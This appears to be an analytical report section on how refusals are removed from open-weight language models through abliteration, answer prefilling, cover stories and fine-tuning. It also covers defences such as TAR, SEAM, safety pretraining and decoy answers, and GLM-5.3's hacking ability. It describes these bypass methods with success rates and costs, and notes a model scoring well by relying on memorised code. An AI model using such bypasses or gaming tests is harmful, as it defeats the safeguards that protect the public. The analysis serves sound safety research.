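Kuo and colleagues tested this with two of the best-known defences against fine-tuning. TAR trains a model to keep refusing after simulated fine-tuning attacks. SEAM is meant to make a model lose its general ability if it is fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The researchers attacked the defended models without fine-tuning them, using abliteration and writing the first words of the answer for the model. Both are well-known attacks that take little compute. Attack success rose from below 10 per cent in nearly every test to between 16 and 96 per cent. A conference abstract of the study, *Jailbreaking Open-Weight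 LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, gives the upper figure as 97 per cent and concludes that current defences "have not moved beyond shallow alignment".

The table shows the results of abliteration for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests, along with each version's score for general knowledge before the attack.

| Version | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
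| Ordinary model | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% | 68.0 |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% | 63.0 |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% | 47.4 |

SEAM made little difference to the final result. TAR resisted much better, but it lowered the knowledge score by more than 20 points, a loss that few developers would accept in a model they want people to use. TAR's resistance is also uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Kuo and colleagues report 77 per cent for the same attack on HarmBench.

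The way Kuo and colleagues counted successes makes the defences look weaker than they would be for many users. They tried up to 96 variants of the attack on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, but someone who shares a stripped model normally has to settle on a single variant. When the researchers chose one variant in advance, by testing variants on other requests, the SEAM model answered 58, 84 and 8 per cent of the three sets, and the TAR model 6, 30 and 40 per cent. Someone who downloaded that copy would get many more refusals than the headline figures suggest, though a skilled attacker could keep trying other variants.

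Kuo and colleagues also built a defence that simulates abliteration during training. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reduced the success rate of abliteration from 99 to 65 per cent but left that of fine-tuning at about 77 per cent. When they combined it with TAR, the rates were 67 per cent for abliteration and 43 per cent for fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, the new defence also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 11 per cent. The researchers present it as an initial step and conclude that robust safety will require removing harmful knowledge.

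None of these figures measures how much more time or money an attacker would need. A drop in success from 99 to 65 per cent might mean weeks more work or a few more dollars of computing, and the studies don't establish which. So far nobody has shown that this kind of training makes safeguards slow or expensive to remove while leaving a model as useful as before.

### Changing what a model learns

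Developers can also add safeguards earlier, during pre-training. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 that were pre-trained with different safety measures. These included filtering out unsafe text, rewriting unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones, tagging harmful material, and adding examples of refusals. The researchers abliterated each version and gave it 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests.

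The edit removed many refusals from the standard SmolLM2 and from a version with only filtering and rewriting, even though that version had refused more harmful requests than any other before the edit. The version that combined all the measures still refused most harmful requests afterwards. Agnihotri and colleagues think the combination spreads safety across more of the model's internal features, leaving no single direction for an attacker to erase.

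The result is promising, but the test was small. With 50 harmful requests, a refusal rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The researchers used one simple form of abliteration, and even a Qwen3 model with no special protection lost no refusals in their test. Russinovich later searched for an attack that worked and removed refusals from a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore come from the weakness of the attack. Nobody has shown that the combined recipe would withstand a stronger attack or work on a model hundreds of times larger.

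Developers can also use filtering to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model altogether. An attacker who removes the refusals would then have to find that knowledge and supply it, either in the prompt or by further training.

The Chinese developer Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company tried to limit misuse by removing material on cyberattacks from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the filtered model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over it.

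Hacking is probably a hard case for filtering. A model that can read code, find errors and plan a long task has most of the skills it needs to attack a computer, and developers want it to have them. Filtering may work better where the danger depends on specialised facts that most users never need, as with some of the biological material that OpenAI kept out of gpt-oss. Filtering also has to happen before the model learns the material. Developers can try to remove knowledge from a finished model, a process called unlearning, but Russinovich avoided that approach because attackers have often recovered the removed knowledge.

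### Decoy answers

Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusals and tries to make the resulting model less useful. His method trains a model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and then to answer dangerous requests fluently but with a critical mistake. The attacker can't tell which answers contain a mistake by reading them. In chemistry or biology, testing them by experiment may take a lot of time and money.

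He first used a harmless marker phrase to test whether a model could be trained to behave differently after abliteration. When he simulated abliteration during training, the model produced the phrase in 0.55 per cent of answers before a real attack and 99.98 per cent afterwards. With ordinary training, it produced the phrase in 78.31 per cent of answers before the attack and 0.14 per cent afterwards. A developer can therefore teach a model a behaviour that rarely appears until an attacker edits the weights.

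Russinovich then applied the idea to dangerous chemical and biological requests in eight models from five families. Seven met the standards he had set in advance. After an attack, 51 to 90 per cent of their answers contained what an AI judge considered a fatal flaw. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models after the same kind of attack. The seven models still refused dangerous requests before an attack, and their scores in school mathematics fell by no more than 2 points.

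But an attacker can ask the same question many times and combine the answers. With 64 answers per request, this method recovered a fully correct procedure for 2 of 24 requests to the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 15 of 24 requests to a larger Qwen model. Outside information also weakens the defence. When Russinovich further trained the stripped 14-billion-parameter model on hazardous answers from another model, the share of answers with fatal flaws fell from 83 to 30 per cent. Even then, only 6.8 per cent of its answers were fully usable, compared with 15.4 per cent from an undefended stripped model.

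The defence works only for a model's first release, because an attacker who can download an unprotected copy has no reason to use the protected one. It also has no effect on prompt attacks, which do not change the weights. The defence could endanger the public, because a wrong instruction can be more dangerous than a correct one. In Russinovich's audit, 6.9 per cent of the defended models' outputs showed a possible increase in hazard, compared with 1.3 per cent of naturally flawed outputs from undefended models. People who use a stripped model for innocent reasons could also receive confident falsehoods.

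Decoys do not change how many people have a stripped model, but they reduce the harm each person can do with it. They could also make a later publication more harmful. A paper explaining how to tell decoys from correct answers would restore much of a model's value to misusers, and the fact that removing refusals was already easy would not justify publishing it.

### Whether newer models resist more

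If developers were already learning from published attacks, newer models' safeguards should be harder to remove than older models'. Young tested this in November 2026 with five pairs of older and newer models. The models in four pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and those in the fifth were smaller. He edited each model with several methods that erase refusal directions and with one newer method that doesn't use directions. Every edit had the same search budget and the same limit on how far it could change the model's responses to harmless prompts. An AI judge then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

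The table gives the difference within each pair in percentage points. A positive number means that the newer model refused more often.

| Pair | Before editing | After erasing directions (average) | After the newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3.8 27B | +13 | +11 | +34 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B | +1 | +5 | −26 |
| OLMo 2 32B and Olmo 3.1 32B | +1 | +37 | −3 |
| Mistral Small, 2024 and 2025 | +18 | −1 | −1 |
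| Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 4B | +16 | +17 | +14 |

Resistance did not rise uniformly. It changed by −1 to +37 points when Young erased directions, and by −26 to +34 points with the newer method. The newer OLMo model clearly resisted losing its directions but did not clearly resist the newer method, and in the Gemma pair the newer method worked much better on the newer model. The results also depended on the choice of requests. Gemma's small increase after erasing directions came entirely from requests for malicious code, and on the other requests the newer model refused less.

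Young ran each edit once on the four larger pairs and twice on the small pair. There, the remaining refusal rate differed between runs by a median of 9.4 percentage points and by as much as 25. That pair's 14-point increase under the newer method disappeared on the second run. Only the OLMo increase could be distinguished from variation of this size under both of Young's statistical models.

More effort also overcame some of the resistance. After Young's best edits, two of the newer models still refused 11 and 14 per cent of harmful requests. Stripped copies that other people had already shared refused only about 1 per cent, and their average ability scores were within a point of the originals'. A model can therefore appear resistant in a test that limits effort, even though a persistent hobbyist could remove its safeguards.

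The study compared ordinary releases, so it doesn't show how resistant a model could be if its developer made resistance a priority. But two and a half years after the refusal finding, safeguards were still easy to remove from the models people use. The assumption of a low baseline has held so far, but only because developers have not found or adopted a training method that makes it false.

### What publication gave defenders

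Several defences build directly on the refusal finding. Kuo and colleagues simulate abliteration in their training method, and Russinovich simulates it to create his decoys. The defences that Young collects also start from the refusal direction, which they protect, spread out or disguise.

In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) strengthen the direction that abliteration removes from a model's weights. The refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 81.3 to 99.5 per cent in a 6-billion-parameter model and from 79.5 to 92.7 per cent in a smaller Llama model. On one set of jailbreaks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's failure rate fell from 90.7 to 36.7 per cent. General ability mostly changed little, but the smallest model complied with 7 per cent fewer harmless requests. The researchers also used the method to restore refusals in models that others had fine-tuned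 to be uncensored.

A company or a careful user can use this method to make a model safer against prompt attacks with few resources. It does much less to stop people who want a model without refusals, because they control their own copy and would not apply the method. They could also try to edit the refusals out again.

Defenders would probably have learned the general lesson without Arditi's 2024 paper. Wei and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could remove a model's safeguards by changing a small part of it. Qi and colleagues published their work on opening words in the same month as Arditi's paper and based it largely on prompt and fine-tuning attacks. TAR and SEAM respond to fine-tuning, and filtering dangerous material from training data doesn't depend on understanding how refusal works. Defences that depend on knowing about the refusal direction would have come later, but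 perhaps not much later, because other researchers were close to finding it.

Counting every defence against abliteration as a benefit of publishing the attack is also somewhat circular, because nobody would have needed the defence if the attack had stayed unknown. These defences are a net gain only to the extent that attackers would have found the method anyway, or that the defences also stop other attacks. Kuo's method alone did not improve resistance to fine-tuning, but combining it with TAR helped slightly, lowering the attack success rate from 50 to 43 per cent.

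Better testing is a clearer benefit. A developer who tested SEAM only against the fine-tuning attacks it was designed to resist might have concluded that a dangerous model was safe to release. Kuo and colleagues could show otherwise because abliteration was public and easy to run. Developers who learn of such a weakness before release can still change their decision, but few seem to check for one, since their technical reports rarely include tests of tampering.

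Researchers sometimes claim more than this. Wollschläger and colleagues wrote that because their methods require access to a model's internals, their findings mainly help defenders and do little to compromise deployed systems. That is reasonable for closed models, but attackers have the same access as defenders to open-weight models, and many deployed systems now run on them. Their more general argument, that the value of understanding refusal outweighs the risk, is easier to accept, because removing a model's safeguards already took few resources when they published in 2025.

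The same reasoning applies to Kuo and colleagues' attack on TAR and SEAM. Both of their methods were well known, other researchers had already broken these defences by adjusting the fine-tuning, and the models were small. Publishing a similar attack on a powerful new model would be a different decision if its developer had already released it and relied on hardened refusals, because the attack might be what made removing those refusals affordable. Researchers who test a hardened model before its release can report a weakness while the developer still has time to fix it.

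## What GLM-5.3 shows about more capable open models

In 2024, Arditi's team thought the risk of misuse from language models at the time might be fairly low, but warned that rapid progress could soon make it significant. GLM-5.3 is a good test of that warning. The Chinese developer Z.ai released it as an open-weight model in August 2026, and it can build working attacks on widely used software with very little human help.

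### From the announcement to the first stripped copies

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It held the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai released the weights at the end of the month. Modified copies were online within days, according to *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), and Hugging Face removed one of the stripped copies in early October.

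The cybersecurity skill that worried Z.ai in GLM-5.3 was partly unintended. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company made the model purely by further training GLM-5.2, with the same architecture and 753 billion parameters. Z.ai rewarded the model for finding security flaws but did not intend it to become so much better at exploiting them. Its score on ExploitBench, a test of that ability, more than doubled from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. GLM-5.2 had come out only two months earlier, so anyone who had learned to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards soon had a much more dangerous model to work on.

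According to Baptista and Chen's news report on the launch, Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy, as Z.ai presumably knew from the risk framework it had co-written. The two-week delay gave Z.ai's partners a head start and the company time to work on refusals, but whatever hardening it did then didn't stop people from removing the refusals.

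### How capable the model is

ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model being tested receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Three organisations have published results for GLM-5.3 on this test, and at first sight the results conflict.

| Tester | What counts | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
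| Z.ai, August | Z.ai's own scoring | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI, 17 September | Best of three attempts, with partial credit | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| Anthropic, 29 September | Complete exploits, per attempt | 12.2% (50 of 410) | Claude Mythos Preview: 13.7% (56 of 410) |

The Anthropic figures come from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). On this test, GLM-5.3 did about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. The difference of 6 exploits in 410 attempts is too small to separate them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models.

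These results are compatible because they compare GLM-5.3 with different models. Anthropic compared it with a model announced in April, and CAISI compared it with the best US model by September. GLM-5.3 appeared in August and roughly matches the April model, which puts it about four months behind. Vonk points out that both comparisons tested the American models with their safeguards switched off. The scores therefore measure what the models can do, which for Mythos Preview is far more than the public could get from it.

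Other tests gave similar results. *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that an evaluation published by Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October found the model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen simulated attacks based on real incidents, each with several dependent stages. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model. It failed the other ten every time, so it is still far from a reliable attacker.

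Irregular also found a reason to discount the model's scores on a separate test, in which it had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code it remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what has changed, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw. But GLM-5.3 can find unknown flaws too. An Anthropic researcher had it work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. It found several new bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

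Open-weight models had not been this capable for long. In July, US government testers and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, could not run code of its choice on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lagged closed ones in cybersecurity by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and that the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months by the time of GLM-5.2. Judged by ability alone, the significant risk that the 2024 paper anticipated took about two years to arrive for this kind of misuse.

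### What it took to get past the refusals

GLM-5.3 refuses direct requests to attack a critical system. Anthropic's team tried three ways to get around this refusal in a simulated setting, with 50 attempts per variant, and Vonk reports the results.

| Method | Access the attacker needs | GLM-5.3 complied | Same method on hosted Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cover story about an authorised exercise | Sending text | 64% | Claude refused |
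| Writing the start of the model's reasoning for it | Control over how the model runs | 92% | Not available to users |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | Not available to users |

Fasano and colleagues correctly write that these attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models, but only the cover story was a fair comparison of the two companies' safeguards. The other two methods failed because Anthropic doesn't let its customers use them. Their failure shows a benefit of hosting a model and is not evidence about the quality of Claude's safety training.

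Only abliteration is a white-box attack, and it had little room to improve on the alternatives. With 50 attempts, the 64 per cent rate has a margin of error of about 13 points, and the gap between 92 and 100 per cent could be chance. Anyone running a private copy could therefore get nearly complete compliance on these tasks without changing the weights.

Abliteration made a bigger difference on a separate set of clearly harmful requests. GLM-5.3 refused more than 90 per cent of them before the edit and 2 to 12 per cent afterwards, depending on the test, and it did no worse on science questions. Abliteration had done little damage to models of 70 billion parameters, and this result is some evidence that the same is true of much larger ones. But science questions are a narrow check on a model whose main danger lies in long technical tasks.

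The edit cost much more than anything in the 2024 literature. Anthropic's team used about 2,200 GPU hours, worth roughly $4,400, and estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours, or $1,200. Arditi and colleagues reported spending under $5 on a 70-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.3 is about eleven times as large, so if cost grew in proportion to size, the edit would have cost at most $54. It actually cost about 80 times that, and the estimate for an experienced team is about 22 times that. Some of the difference may come from trial and error that the 2024 figure leaves out.

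The defence of publication relied on fine-tuning being as cheap as the edit, but nobody appears to have published the cost of fine-tuning the refusals out of GLM-5.3. Scaling up Volkov's price for a 70-billion-parameter model gives about $27, but the same kind of scaling badly underestimated the cost of the edit. Fine-tuning might cost hundreds of dollars or many thousands. Until someone measures it, we can't say whether the refusal finding raised or lowered the cost of removing this model's refusals, or changed it at all.

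Anthropic's two estimates imply that knowing what to do saves roughly 1,600 GPU hours, or about $3,200. The earlier studies did not estimate this saving. The researchers who lacked this knowledge worked at a leading AI company, so a hobbyist starting from nothing would probably waste more. Good public tools and guides could save a newcomer some of this money, but not the cost of the hardware, because GLM-5.3 is far too large for a home computer. Someone who only wants to use a copy with its safeguards already removed doesn't have to pay for the editing, but still has to rent data-centre machines to run it.

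Anthropic has an interest in these results because it competes with Z.ai, which sells access to GLM-5.3 cheaply. Anthropic also doesn't release its own weights, and its report ends by asking governments to test the model's successors. The main findings don't depend on trusting Anthropic, since CAISI and Irregular found similar abilities and anyone can repeat the tests on the published weights. The description of the release as lacking "meaningful safeguards" is more open to dispute, because Z.ai trained the model to refuse and spent two weeks on further checks, though the refusals were easy to bypass.

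### When a white-box attack is redundant

Irregular tested the official release, with its safety training intact, and the model refused none of the thirteen attack scenarios, so removing its refusals would not have helped an attacker with the same tasks.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) had found the same weakness in the previous model. The model mostly refused 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks did little to change that and often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI had it develop exploits as an agent, working step by step with software tools, it refused none of the ten tasks. Writing exploits is normal work for security testers, so a model that judges a request by its stated purpose will help an attacker who doesn't state a malicious one.

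CAISI described its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because people can also remove an open-weight model's refusals. Removing them would make no practical difference for exploit development, where the refusal rate was already zero. But it would matter a lot for the openly malicious requests, and probably for sensitive questions about biology, where GLM-5.2 was also moderately resistant to jailbreaks.

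The harm a white-box attack adds therefore depends on what the model can do and how well its refusals resist ordinary prompts. Both affect h, the extra harm per misuser in the marginal-risk formula. As an invented example, suppose an average misuser could do 10 units of harm with one unrestricted model and 100 with a later, more capable one. If a cover story already works 64 per cent of the time, the misuser can do 64 per cent of that harm with the intact model, and removing its refusals adds the remaining 36 per cent.

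| How often a cover story works | Harm added per person, less capable model | Harm added per person, more capable model |
|---|---|---|
| 64% | 3.6 | 36 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 95 |

Suppose that because of a new paper, 50 more out of 10,000 would-be misusers get a stripped model. With the less capable model and the weak refusals, the paper adds 180 units of harm. With the more capable model, it adds 1,800, although the number of people is the same. An effect on access too small to worry about in 2024 can be serious two years later, even if nobody publishes anything new.

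In the bottom row, where developers have trained a capable model to see through cover stories, the 50 people can do 4,750 more units of harm with a stripped copy than with the intact model, which is now nearly useless to them. Better refusals still reduce the total harm, since everyone without a stripped copy gets less help. But they also make each white-box attack more useful to a misuser, so the decision to publish one matters more as safety training improves.

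A patient user has even less need of the attack than the example suggests. If each cover story had an independent 64 per cent chance of working, a user would have an 87 per cent chance of at least one success in two tries and a 95 per cent chance in three. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because failures probably cluster on the same requests, as they did when attackers tried several strings on GPT-4. A stripped model is still more convenient for an agent that must work for hours, because a single refusal can interrupt the job.

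### The dispute over observed harm

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 and warned that open-weight models with nearly the best cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, replied to this sort of warning on 6 October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had crossed the capability threshold that caused such alarm in April, but that more than a month after the weights came out there was little public evidence that much had changed. He added that if Claude Mythos had leaked, the world would have been "more or less fine".

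Lambert treated the warnings as a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple the internet's infrastructure and cause harm on an unprecedented scale. He was right that this had not happened, but he also expected a leaked Mythos to cause a clear increase in security incidents, which he described as an acceleration more than a step change. Marginal risk measures this kind of increase, so the absence of a catastrophe is not evidence that the added risk is small.

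Within weeks, security researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to speak of "Black October", and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suspended withdrawals after a suspected theft. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for the expensive changes ahead. To illustrate what still stands between a capable model and actual harm, he cited a web page that the research group Epoch AI had built with GLM-5.3, which could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page and then profit from the stolen files.

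*Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists, as of 30 November, a $6.34 billion loss at Binance, breaches at several software companies and several serious new flaws. It does not attribute any of them to GLM-5.3, and it also includes events that were not attacks, such as a halt to US flights caused by a router upgrade. No public report appears to have linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, with or without its safeguards.

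That absence is weak evidence of safety. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* explains why privately run models appeal to criminal groups. Much of these groups' work consists of connected tasks, and agents could help with all of them, breaking into a network and spreading through it while a person checks in occasionally. The public knows about earlier attacks of this kind partly because Anthropic saw them on its own service and described them. Nobody can see the same thing happening on a rented machine running a private copy of a model. Misuse of an open-weight model could therefore be as common as misuse of a hosted one and still produce many fewer public cases.

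The growth in reported flaws is equally hard to interpret. It might mean that software is becoming safer, at least where maintainers can keep up with repairs, because defenders use these models too and criminals have less time to exploit a flaw that someone reports and fixes. Z.ai told reporters that its own tests had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Closed models also contributed to the rise, so even a perfect count of flaws and attacks would not isolate the effect of GLM-5.3's release.

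To connect the harm to white-box research, investigators would need to show that an attacker used GLM-5.3, that the copy's safeguards had been removed, and that the intact model would have refused the task. Irregular's results make the last condition doubtful for many hacking tasks.

### Dividing the responsibility

Z.ai's decision to release the weights contributed most, because without it there would be no private copies to misuse. The company knew about the danger and had delayed the release because of it. Another developer would probably have released a comparable model eventually. The lag that AISI measured suggests this would have taken months, though Z.ai's own models helped set that pace, so the wait might have been longer without the company.

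Z.ai argued for release on the grounds that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed companies should not decide who gets them. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3. However, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities using Mythos Preview under restricted access, so a good part of the defensive benefit doesn't require publishing the weights. Restricted access still doesn't help the small teams that no company selects, which Z.ai said it wanted to help.

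The model's refusals are also weak against ordinary prompts. This is a separate failing, and Z.ai had notice of it, because CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 appeared about five weeks before GLM-5.3 was announced. Claude refused the same cover story, which suggests that a developer can do better, although Claude's outside classifiers may have helped. Stronger refusals would not have stopped anyone from removing them, but many attackers who can now rely on ordinary prompts would have had to remove the refusals or find a copy without them.

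The people who stripped the safeguards from GLM-5.3 and posted the results turned a job costing $1,200 or more into a free download. The maker who advertised a copy for hacking can't plausibly claim not to have known how it would be used. All of them depended on software that automates the work and on sites that host the files. The makers of those tools are further from any particular harm, but they had two years to reconsider as models became more capable.

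The refusal finding accounts for a smaller share of the danger. Anthropic's team used abliteration, so the method described in 2024 evidently still works in some form on a model ten times larger and far more capable. It is less clear how much the finding contributed to the copies that spread, because their makers may have used fine-tuning or a newer method that doesn't rely on refusal directions. If they would have produced a copy within a few weeks without the finding, it brought the danger forward by those weeks.

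How much the finding adds to the risk also depends on the kind of misuse. It added almost nothing for exploit development, because the intact model already helped with that. But GLM-5.3 refused more than nine in ten openly malicious requests, so an easier way to remove its refusals could make a real difference to someone who couldn't have fine-tuned it.
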